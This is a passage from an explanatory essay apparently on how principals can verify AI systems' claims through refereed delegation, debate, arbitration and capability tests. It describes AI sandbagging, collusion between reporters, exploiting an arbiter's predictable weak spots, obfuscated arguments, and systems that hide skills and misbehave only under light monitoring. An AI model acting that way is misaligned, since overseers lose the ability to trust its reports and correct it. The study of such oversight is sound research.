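Because two providers do the job, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on the A100 takes about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much compute as a single ordinary run. On the T4, an older GPU with less memory, it takes about 9.5 times as much. Both require much more compute than trusting one provider, but far less than producing a cryptographic proof.

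Another method, which Arun and colleagues attribute to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records some of the rounding decisions so that a second provider can follow them. It slows the training of GPT-2, an early language model, by only 20–40%. But it produces 18 megabytes of records per training step, and it fails if a hardware difference is too large for the extra precision to absorb.

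The version of RepOps published in 2025 worked on one GPU at a time and only with 32-bit numbers. Developers often use less precise numbers to save memory, and they spread large models over many GPUs, which creates more sums that the software would have to compute in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues left this to future work, so their measurements don't show how much overhead the method would add for the largest models.

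Verde also can't guarantee a correct result when both providers are dishonest. If their results differ, the referee will expose one of them but may accept the other's wrong result. Arun and colleagues say that a working system would need providers who are unlikely to collude, and would have to pay them for taking part in disputes as well as for the job.

### The verifier's dilemma

Having two providers do every job at least doubles the cost. It would be cheaper to have one provider do the work and another party check it, but the checker may then have no reason to check, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. If the scheme deters cheating, almost every result is correct, and the checker can save effort by approving everything. Once the provider realises this, it can cheat safely.

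If a check costs 10 and the checker earns 1,000 for exposing a false result, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1% of results are false. A larger reward lowers this threshold but never removes it. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that the problem is general when the checker reports only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes and checking costs something. Under these conditions, no payments can produce an equilibrium in which the provider always works honestly and the checker always checks. The best available result is a mixture in which each is honest some of the time. In Khalil's model of auditing, a principal who can't commit to audits faces much the same problem.

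Large bonds don't solve the problem either. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose that providers post a bond, which a challenger can win by exposing an error. A challenge is profitable only if the bond exceeds the cost of the challenge divided by the probability of an error. If a challenge costs 10 and one result in 100,000 is wrong, the bond has to be more than 1 million. Shi and Joo suggest subsidising some challengers so that they investigate even when they don't expect a profit.

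The Minimal Refereed Mechanism avoids the dilemma by requiring the second provider to submit the root of a Merkle tree, not just a verdict. The provider can produce the root only by doing the job or by copying its partner's report. In the earlier example, a provider that copied an honest partner's report would make 110 instead of 10, so the client has to keep each report secret until both are in.

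Kong and colleagues note that a client with many jobs could send most of them to one provider and the rest to two. This would nearly halve the cost, but it presumably works only if the providers can't tell which jobs were sent to two.

### Planting something to find

Another solution is for the client to plant harmless markers or deliberate errors, known as flags, in some of the work so that checkers always have something to find. If a check costs 10 and the client plants errors in 5% of jobs, a reward of 250 for each one found makes checking profitable even when nobody cheats. Checkers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the check.

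This is harder on a blockchain, a shared record that many parties maintain without a central authority, because there is no trusted party to confirm what a checker found. Zhao and colleagues designed their scheme for this setting. Several checkers examine the same work, and the payments depend only on how their reports compare, as in peer prediction.

In one example, half of the pieces of work carry one of two equally likely kinds of flag, and a checker who looks at flagged work finds the flag half the time. A checker who has found a flag knows that another honest checker has a 50% chance of finding the same one. For someone who hasn't looked, the chance that another checker will report either particular flag is only 12.5%. The payments can exploit this difference.

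Suppose a check costs 1. A checker who reports finding nothing receives 12 if the other checker also found nothing and loses 48 otherwise. A checker who reports a flag receives 12 if the other's report is the same and loses 4 otherwise. A checker who reports cheating receives 24 if the other does too and loses 4 otherwise. The reward for cheating is higher because an honest checker in this example recognises it only a quarter of the time, so even a correct report often goes unmatched. These payments are only an illustration, but they meet Zhao and colleagues' conditions. If the other checker is honest, the average payments are:

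| What the checker does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Checks, finds nothing and says so | 2 |
| Checks, finds a flag and reports it | 4 |
| Checks, finds cheating and reports it | 3 |
| Doesn't check, reports finding nothing | −3 |
| Doesn't check, reports a flag | −2 |
| Doesn't check, reports cheating when there is none | −4 |

A checker who skips the work loses money, while one who does it makes an average profit of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist in a wide range of cases and can be found with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

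Their assumptions are demanding. Everyone must know how common the flags are and how likely a checker is to find them. Checkers' errors must be independent, and honest work must never look like cheating. Most importantly, the other checkers must be honest. In the example, two checkers who both report "nothing" without looking receive 12 each, far more than they would make by checking, so this is also an equilibrium.

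With many checkers, the scheme can tolerate a few who collude or act maliciously. The share it can tolerate depends on the size of the rewards for honesty relative to the largest payment. For the payments above, that share is only about 1% of the other checkers, though better-chosen payments would raise it. With two checkers, a single dishonest one removes the guarantee.

Colluding checkers can also let one of them do the check and have the rest copy the result. Zhao and colleagues show that schemes that score checkers in pairs and reward agreement can't prevent this when the checkers pool what they have seen. They consider it fairly harmless because at least one checker has done the work. It matters more when there are only two reporters, because the principal then pays for a second opinion but receives a copy of the first, including any mistake in it.

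A principal who uses two AI systems is usually in a better position than a blockchain, because the principal can plant errors and knows where they are. The principal can then reward each system for the planted errors that system finds, without relying on the other system's honesty.

### What a correct run proves

Refereed delegation can show that a particular program produced a particular output. If a company asks a model whether its code has a serious flaw and the model answers "no", two providers and a referee can establish that this was the model's answer, but not that the code is sound. A model that overlooks the flaw, or was trained to conceal flaws, will give the same answer on both providers' machines. The hashes will match, so the referee will have no dispute to resolve.

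The method therefore protects the client against a dishonest provider, but not against a dishonest or mistaken model. It could still help a regulator confirm that a test score came from the model a developer intends to release, or that a training run used the data the developer listed. Both are claims about a computation, so the regulator could verify them without trusting the developer's machines.

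Such a claim can be checked only if the developer fixes every detail of the computation in advance, including the model's parameters, the input, the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic. If the model searched the web or used other outside tools, the providers would also need a record of what these returned, and rerunning the program wouldn't show that the record was genuine. The second provider also needs a copy of the model, which the developer may refuse to share if it keeps its parameters secret.

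## Can arbitration settle claims that need judgement?

A company may want to know whether an AI system's argument is sound, or whether its plan for moving customer records to new servers is safe. Someone has to think such questions through, because rerunning a program can't answer them, and the people best qualified to judge have little time.

### Betting on what a judge would believe

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2020) proposes a way to ration a judge's time. He wrote the proposal in 2014, with a view to letting very intelligent machines make decisions for people. Alice and Bob disagree, and both want to convince Judy, who knows much less than they do. Judy could decide whom to believe if she thought for long enough, but first she offers them a bet on her verdict, in which the one she sides with receives $100 and the other pays $100. If either refuses, Judy can treat the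 matter as settled without hearing any arguments. If both accept, she hears them out.

Small bets show little about what Alice and Bob believe, because Alice would happily risk 10 cents to win 1 cent if that gave her a chance to persuade Judy. Judy therefore raises the stakes. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to risk $200 to win $100, as if each had at least a two-thirds chance of winning. Judy can accept both bets, collect $200 from the loser and pay the winner $100, which leaves her with $100 whatever she decides. If her time is worth $300, she asks them to risk $600 to win $300. Either they both agree, and the profit pays for her time, or they become more cautious until they accept nearly the same odds. If their odds converge in this way, Judy uses them as her estimate of who is right and doesn't hear the arguments.

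In Christiano's scheme, Judy hears a dispute when the parties will pay enough for it, whereas the scheme with two AI reporters uses a random draw. Charging the parties saves her time for cases where both sides expect to win, but it favours whoever can afford to lose. A principal could combine the two methods by hearing one dispute in ten at ten times the stakes, if the parties can cover the larger loss.

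Alice and Bob can also bet on parts of an argument. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can give figures for each country, then for each side of the Mississippi, and so on down to a single hill, where the count is easy to check. If Alice summarises a study, Bob can offer a summary that he considers fairer, and they can bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Judy interprets each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob can't win by revealing later that he meant a word in a technical sense.

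For long arguments, Christiano replaces the dollars with attention points, each worth about a minute of Judy's time. Suppose there are 600 points in total and 100 disputed claims. His rule of thumb is to stake at most 1/√100 of the total, or 60 points, on each claim. Over 100 even bets of 60 points, luck alone typically moves the balance by about 600 points, so higher stakes would let chance decide who can go on arguing. At 60 points per claim, the bets cover 6,000 minutes' worth of claims, although Judy has set aside only 600 minutes.

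A commenter, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who expect to persuade her won't stake that much together, Judy has to risk her own attention by giving them a budget of minutes. A developer that trains both reporters can easily provide such a budget, because it hands out the rewards. Another commenter, Sebastian Marshall, pointed out that honest people may bet too cautiously. Someone who is 99% sure should be willing to risk $80 to win $1, but might well take an opponent's willingness to accept the bet as a sign that they themselves are mistaken.

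The more serious objection, also from cousin_it, is that two experts could collude to mislead Judy, especially if they are AI systems. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs someone to argue for the truth. He was counting on some experts wanting to do so simply because it is the truth, but a principal can't assume that either of two AI systems would want to.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

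*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In one form of arbitration, the judge rules on only one disputed step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, says that a certain function will return the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function line by line. The critic then disputes one line, a call to a standard library, and the writer points to the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company's servers run a different version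 of the library. The judge can look up the version and rule without reading the rest of the code.

The referee in refereed delegation searches for a disputed step in much the same way, but in debate a person can rule on the last step even if no program can. Human time is still expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's rulings. The model would decide most debates, and people would judge some of them to check it.

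### False claims whose flaw nobody can find

An honest provider in refereed delegation can always defend the right step because it has computed every step. But in a debate, a system may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. A dishonest opponent can exploit this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and so on.

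When an argument has ten parts in each of five rounds, guessing finds the flaw once in 100,000 debates on average. The penalty would then have to be about 1 million to deter a lie that gains 10.

The judge can't counter obfuscation by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest critic can also insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

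### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true. Alice gains if these estimates conflict with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
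4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim.
5. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge rules on it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the truth.

Suppose Alice claims that a program is sound because each of its four parts is sound. She and Bob both know that one part is flawed, but neither knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each part has a 75% chance of being sound. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She could pick a part at random and say that 75% is too low. She would gain 25 points if the part is sound and lose 75 if it isn't, so on average she would neither gain nor lose.

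An honest Alice can win if she can answer each of the smaller claims in her argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about those claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this argument a stability value of 4. A proof with 100 steps is much less stable. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be a wrong step somewhere in the proof, and then the proof would always fail.

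The claim that code has no serious flaw is unstable in the same way, because one bad part makes it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the system defending the code should supply enough tests that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. A system that has only an unstable argument for a true claim loses, so the method rejects some sound code, as a company does when it holds back a release after every disagreement. Bob can still defeat false claims that rest on unstable arguments.

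Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With a stability value of 4 and five rounds, a developer needs roughly 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to get a useful signal, compared with 100,000 when Bob guesses among ten parts. But Bob may need far more computing power than Alice. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 128 if she splits each claim in two and about 10 billion if she splits it in ten.

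The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, so a developer would have to find the strategy some other way. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one. A version from July 2026 corrects the original theorem, which defined stability wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

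### How often judges are right

Betting and debate both depend on how well the judge rules when two AI systems contradict each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 507 people and several AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general subject.

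Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single AI expert arguing for one answer did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups of people using a weighted vote improved most, from 45.8% to 65.3%. The AI judges started out more accurate but gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

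*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much weaker judges. The researchers collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and one was right. The main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, are small models that answered only about 20% of these questions correctly on their own. After a debate, they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

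The next table applies these accuracies to the earlier software example, in which a successful lie gains 10, the penalty is 40 and the bounty is 20.

| Judge, after a debate | Accuracy | Share of disagreements to arbitrate | Honest reporter's average result before the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 53% | −10.5 |
| One person | 57.6% | 33% | −5.4 |
| Group of people, weighted vote | 65.3% | 24% | −0.8 |
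| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0% | 17% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 13% | 14.2 |

All of these judges are accurate enough to deter a lone liar, but the first three are below the two-thirds accuracy that an honest reporter needs to profit from a dispute. With a single human judge, raising the bounty to 30 would let the honest reporter break even, but it would also make lying more attractive, so the required arbitration rate would rise from 33% to 45%.

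A qualified expert should do better than these volunteers, who knew little about the subjects they judged. The AI judges' results come from particular sets of questions, so a developer would need to measure accuracy on the kind of claim it wants to check.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

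In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a principal could easily test for both conditions before relying on an AI arbiter.

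### Letting the reporters settle it themselves

Christiano expected Alice and Bob to avoid Judy, the judge, when they could. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, each will risk 60 points to win 40. The loser pays 60, the winner receives 40 and Judy keeps the remaining 20. Alice and Bob would keep more between them if they settled the matter without her, by doing some research or consulting an expert.

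Jiang and colleagues replaced the debate with a joint search for the answer. The two models look for the point that causes their disagreement, say how confident they are, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. With this method, the weak judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

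The judges contributed very little to this result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so if the principal had known which model that was, it would have done slightly better by always trusting that model.

Agreement was sometimes harmful. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o. After the judges discussed these questions, they were right only about 38% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. They assume that neither model is trying to deceive.

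Costly arbitration can't rely on that assumption, and discussion removes the disagreement that would have alerted the principal. A principal that wants the benefit of discussion should therefore collect both reports before the reporters talk, and keep the right to arbitrate any difference between those reports even if the reporters later agree.

### Judges who err in a predictable direction

AI judges can be inconsistent. National Law Review reports that when models were asked the same legal question repeatedly, their answers were consistent 97–100% of the time on questions that tested knowledge, but only 17–61% of the time on questions that required analysis. This random variation makes an arbiter less accurate, but a reporter can't predict it and exploit it.

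An arbitrator that consistently leans towards one side is easier to exploit. In the test that Wolters Kluwer published, people who work for the dispute-resolution platform Kleros gave AI models the files from 99 disputes between customers and a cryptocurrency exchange. With identical instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the 11 rulings that changed, 10 switched from favouring the customer to favouring the company.

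One of these cases involved a charge of about $60 to a card that the customer hadn't used since 2022. The company had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud, while Opus 4.8 still required the customer to prove the claim. The test doesn't show which model was right, but a company that knew about this difference would want Opus 4.8 as the arbiter.

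Models also differ in the legal advice they give. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better opportunity when compensation would fully cover the other side's loss. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

A predictable error can defeat the scheme even if the arbiter is accurate overall. Suppose an arbiter is right in 90% of cases but always wrong in the other 10%, perhaps because it believes any report that cites an official standard. In the software example, arbitrating 14% of disagreements would seem to be enough. But a reporter that recognises the arbiter's weak spot can lie only in those cases. If its peer is honest, each lie earns 5 when there is no arbitration and 10 + 20 = 30 when there is, for an average of

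5(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 5 + 25*q*.

More arbitration increases the reward for this lie. The honest peer loses 40 each time the arbiter rules against it, so it learns to cite the standard too. Eventually both reporters give the answer the arbiter favours, so they no longer disagree.

Researchers call this judge hacking, and it already happens in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human judges' biases can also cause systematic errors when they evaluate more capable AI models.

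One defence is to draw one of three arbiters at random for each dispute, which makes the arbiter harder to predict. If only one of the three has the weak spot, the truth wins two-thirds of the time in those cases, and arbitrating more than 23% of disagreements deters the lie again. This works only if the arbiters have different weaknesses, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

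The principal also has to find the weak spots, which requires cases with known answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had AI models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had done reasonably well in trials on past papers, but the official examiners failed all of them on the written judgment. AI judges' marks for the same work often differed from the examiners'.

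Some questions have no reliable examiners. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes many tasks in AI safety research as "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear standard of success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how a debate might tolerate a limited amount of human error, and a commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone would decide what error rate to assume. A principal that wants to use arbitration for such claims has the same difficulty, because it can't set an arbitration rate without estimating the arbiter's accuracy.

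## Can arbitration verify claims about an AI system's capabilities?

Proving that an AI system can do something is easier than proving that it can't, as in Ben-Porath and Lipman's example of the piano player. If a system says it can't find serious flaws in code and then misses one that the arbiter planted, it may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

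A system has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if a high score leads to restrictions or retraining. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this after learning that a high score would have such consequences.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) give a small example in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*. A principal has one prize to give away, and two types of agent want it. On the only test available, one type passes if it tries and the other always fails. The principal can reserve the prize for agents who can pass, but not for agents who can't, because agents who can pass would fail on purpose.

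Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem of models failing on purpose. Suppose that half of all models have a skill, that a model with the skill passes 90% of the time if it tries, and that a model without it always fails. If every model tries, one failure lowers the chance that a model has the skill from 50% to 9%, and three failures lower it to 0.1%. But if half of the skilled models always fail on purpose, the chance is still 35% after one failure and 33% after three, and more failures can't bring it below a third.

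An arbiter can verify that an AI system is able to do a task by having it demonstrate the task, but a failed test alone never proves that the system lacks the ability. A demonstration is convincing only if a system without the skill couldn't pass the test by guessing or by having seen the answers.

### Who can pass as whom

Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into a general theory of rules for AI agents. They describe each agent by its type, which combines its preferences and its capabilities, including the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The principal knows neither the agent's preferences nor its capabilities. One type can imitate another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can, so a strong system can imitate a weak one but not the reverse.

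In this theory, a report is anything the principal observes before deciding how to use the system. Examples are a test score, an interview, a request to use a tool, or the system's record during a trial period. A system that fails a test on purpose therefore makes a false report, even if it never states anything false.

After the report, the principal recommends what the system should do and sets a reward for each action, or forbids it. The system then learns more about the situation and acts. The rules have to make it both report honestly and follow the recommendation, and it isn't enough to deter each kind of misbehaviour separately. Suppose that a system able to attack software works under close monitoring if it admits this, and under light monitoring if it hides it. Its payoffs might be:

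| | Follows instructions | Misuses the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the skill | 5 | −20 |
| Hides the skill | 3 | 10 |

A system earns 5 if it is honest and obedient, and 3 if it only hides the skill. It loses 20 if it only misuses the skill, but earns 10 if it does both. A principal that considered each temptation separately would wrongly conclude that these rules were safe.

Selection can produce this behaviour even if the system doesn't plan it or understand its situation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, the systems that survive will tend to be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

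### When a test score is useful

In the sandbagging example, the principal decides how much freedom to give a system after seeing how capable it appears. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the system sees it. A biased system prefers an action higher than the right one by an amount *b*. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one. A system's capability is the highest action it can take, and the principal can cap its actions at a lower level, much as a company might cap what an AI system can spend.

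With no limit and a bias *b* of 0.25, the action is always 0.25 too high, which gives a loss of 0.0625. A limit of 0.75 reduces the average loss to about 0.042. It prevents some excessive actions but also blocks some high ones that would have been right. The best limit is 1 − *b*, because the largest error it causes by making actions too low equals the largest error that remains from actions being too high. If the system's capability is already below 1 − *b*, this limit makes no difference.

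Suppose first that more capable systems are less biased. A system with a capability of 0.9 might have a bias of 0.14, so its best limit is 0.86. If it performed only as well as a system with a capability of 0.7 and a bias of 0.22, its limit would be at most 0.78, so it gains nothing by hiding its ability. The weaker system can't fake a higher score. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal then does as well as if it knew every system's capability and bias.

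If more capable systems are more biased, the evaluation is useless. Suppose that bias rises steadily from 0.1 at a capability of 0.5 to 0.3 at a capability of 1. The strongest system should have a limit of 0.7, but a system with a capability of 0.78 should be free to use its full capability. The strongest system would therefore perform on the evaluation as if its capability were 0.78. To prevent this, the principal must never tighten the limit as the score rises, and its best option is to set the same limit for every system. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that limit is about 0.75.

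In this example the principal loses little by not knowing the truth. The strongest system causes an average loss of 0.0547 under the common limit, compared with 0.0540 under its own best limit. The difference would be larger if the strongest systems were much more biased than the rest.

An evaluation can still help if systems of middling capability are the most biased. The principal sets one limit for all of those systems and a looser limit for any system that proves it is much more capable.

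Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. These policies require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. That is sensible if test scores reflect what a model can do, but a model could get fewer restrictions by deliberately scoring lower.

Rewards could help here. In the sandbagging example, the principal can only permit or forbid actions, while the general theory also lets it reward a system for demonstrating a skill. A large enough reward would make up for the tighter limit, and weaker systems couldn't claim it. But the reward would have to be worth more to the system than anything it could gain by hiding the skill.

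### Using one system's answer to check another's

The principal could also ask two systems whose abilities are related, perhaps because they had similar training. Bergemann and colleagues propose a form of peer prediction that they call peer discipline. Each system's report of its own type implies a prediction about the other's report, and the principal scores that prediction.

Their numerical example works as follows if we change its labels to describe a skill. Half of the time both systems have the skill, and half of the time only one does. A system with the skill therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has it too, while a system without the skill is certain that the other has it. The principal asks each system whether it has the skill and pays according to a standard formula for scoring predictions, here multiplied by 45:

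| A system's own answer | Payment if the other answers "yes" | Payment if the other answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I have the skill" | 35 | 5 |
| "No, I don't" | 45 | −45 |

If the other system is honest, a system with the skill receives an average of 25 for saying "yes" and 15 for saying "no". A system without the skill receives an average of 45 for telling the truth and 35 for lying. Lying lowers the average payment by 10 in both cases, so the payments deter any lie that would otherwise gain the system less than 10, without the principal testing anything.

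This depends on strong assumptions. The principal must know what a system of each type believes about the other system, and these beliefs must differ. Suppose a system with the skill thought there was a 51% chance that the other had it, and a system without the skill thought the chance was 50%. To deter a lie worth 10 points, the payment for one of the answers would have to vary by at least 2,000 points depending on the other system's answer. Bergemann and colleagues allow payments this large because they assume no upper limit on rewards. If the beliefs are identical, as they would be if the two systems' skills were unrelated, no payment is large enough.

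Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If one system always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no", neither gains by changing its answer. Changing would lower the first system's payoff from 5 to −45 and the second's from 45 to 35. The principal then learns nothing from their answers. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion, and rules that would prevent such equilibria, to future work.

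If a test can settle a claim, testing is much safer than using these payments. Peer scoring might still be useful for claims of inability, for which a test provides little evidence, but only if the principal has good evidence about how the two systems' abilities are related.

### Tests that capable systems sometimes fail

Even a capable system will miss some planted flaws. Ball and Kattwinkel study tests that each type of agent passes only with some probability. The agent makes a claim, the principal chooses a test, and the agent privately decides whether to try. The principal sees only whether the agent passes.

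Suppose a capable system passes test A 80% of the time and a weaker one 20%. On test B, the figures are 60% and 30%. The principal never needs test B to check a claim of skill, because it can use test A and accept only three-quarters of the passes, chosen at random. The capable system then succeeds 60% of the time, as on test B, but the weaker one succeeds only 15% of the time instead of 30%. Ball and Kattwinkel call test A more discerning for the capable type. They prove that if there is a most discerning test for every claim, the principal can use those tests alone, whatever decision it has to make.

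Repeating a test also makes it more reliable when systems are trying to pass. If the principal requires two passes in three independent attempts at test A, a capable system succeeds 90% of the time and a weaker one 10%. If a system gains 10 from a false claim, a penalty of 1.2 for failing is then enough to deter it.

Ball and Kattwinkel note that unlimited penalties would make up for a weak test, much as they do for rare audits. In their applications, honest agents always pass and anyone can walk away, so the worst penalty for failing is to get nothing. If honest agents sometimes fail, a large penalty also discourages true claims. In the example with three attempts, a penalty above about 86 would stop a capable system from claiming its skill.

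These improvements don't help with a claim of inability, because a capable system can fail on purpose every time. An arbiter would need evidence that the system had tried. In Ball and Kattwinkel's prize example, the principal could reserve the prize for agents unable to pass the test if agents couldn't fail it on purpose.

Researchers are trying to bring out hidden skills, for example by adding a small amount of random noise to a model. Bergemann and colleagues say that such techniques could make some kinds of sandbagging harder. But they cite studies in which capabilities stayed hidden despite attempts to draw them out, and one in which models resisted training meant to reveal them. If a model still fails after a serious attempt to bring out a skill, that is better evidence that it lacks the skill than an ordinary failed test, but it is not proof.

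### Which of two models is better?

Some claims compare two systems, such as a developer's claim that its new model predicts protein interactions more accurately than a rival's. Checking even one prediction may take an expensive experiment. *Refereed Learning* extends refereed delegation to comparisons like this. A learner with little computing power has to choose between two models without knowing how they work. It gets help from two parties with more computing power, called provers, at least one of which is honest.

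The method concentrates on the inputs where the models disagree. Suppose one model is wrong on 10 inputs in a million, the other is wrong on 20, and they never err on the same input. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 3% chance of including an error. But the models disagree on 30 inputs in a million, and the better model is right on two-thirds of these. A random sample of 100 disagreements would almost certainly show which model is better.

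The learner can't find such rare disagreements by itself, so it gets them from the provers in these steps:

1. One prover says how many disagreements there are in total and in each half of the set of possible inputs. If a number is false, the other prover points to a half where the count is wrong.
2. They keep halving, as in refereed delegation, until one input is left for the learner to check. The provers then swap roles.
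3. Once the learner has a reliable count, it picks a random position in the list of disagreements. The provers supply the input at that position, and the learner uses the same counting method to check that it is the right one.
4. The provers report the true answer for each input in the sample. If they contradict each other, the learner checks one disputed answer and accepts the rest from the prover who was right about it.

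The learner then chooses the model with fewer errors in the sample. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + *ε* times the better model's. The learner can make *ε* as small as it likes, but halving a small *ε* roughly quadruples the communication. To get a comparable guarantee with a single prover, the learner would have to check the true answer for almost every possible input instead of just one. When some errors are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + *ε*, so the learner might choose a model about three times as bad as the better one.

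If the provers don't already know where the models disagree, they have to run both on essentially every possible input, and each binary digit added to the input length doubles the number of possible inputs. *Refereed Learning* shows that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, even having the models' full code doesn't remove the need for this much work in general. The method is impractical for comparing language models on every possible prompt, but it can be efficient for simple models that depend on only a few known features of the input.

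The work becomes manageable if the learner also accepts a small fixed error. With a fixed error of 0.001 and an *ε* of 0.5, the provers run each model on roughly 5,000 inputs and find the true answer for about five of them, ignoring constant factors. The learner must still be able to check the true answer for an input it chooses. If it sees true answers only for random inputs, it needs about 1,000 such answers.

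The guarantee requires one honest prover. *Refereed Learning* suggests that such methods often work with two self-interested provers whose goals conflict, as those of two competing developers might. But the comparison measures only how well each model performs when queried, so a model that was sandbagging could lose to a less capable one.

### A dispute about a hidden skill

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model can't write working attacks on software. A second AI system, run by an independent firm that has tested the model, reports that the model can. The regulator, as the principal, sends the dispute to a testing laboratory, which acts as the arbiter.

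The arbiter should start with the second system, because only that side can prove its claim with a demonstration. The arbiter can ask it for the exact instructions that led the model to succeed, then try them on 20 new programs with planted flaws in a closed test environment. Refereed delegation can confirm that the results came from the model in dispute. If a model without the skill would succeed by luck on 5% of the programs, it would have a 0.3% chance of five or more successes. The arbiter could safely treat five successes as proof, provided the instructions didn't contain most of the attack.

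If the demonstration fails, the arbiter can ask the developer for its test results and training records, and for permission to train a copy of the model on similar tasks. A copy that succeeds after very little training probably had most of the skill already. The arbiter's possible findings are:

| Result | Ruling | What the arbiter still doesn't know |
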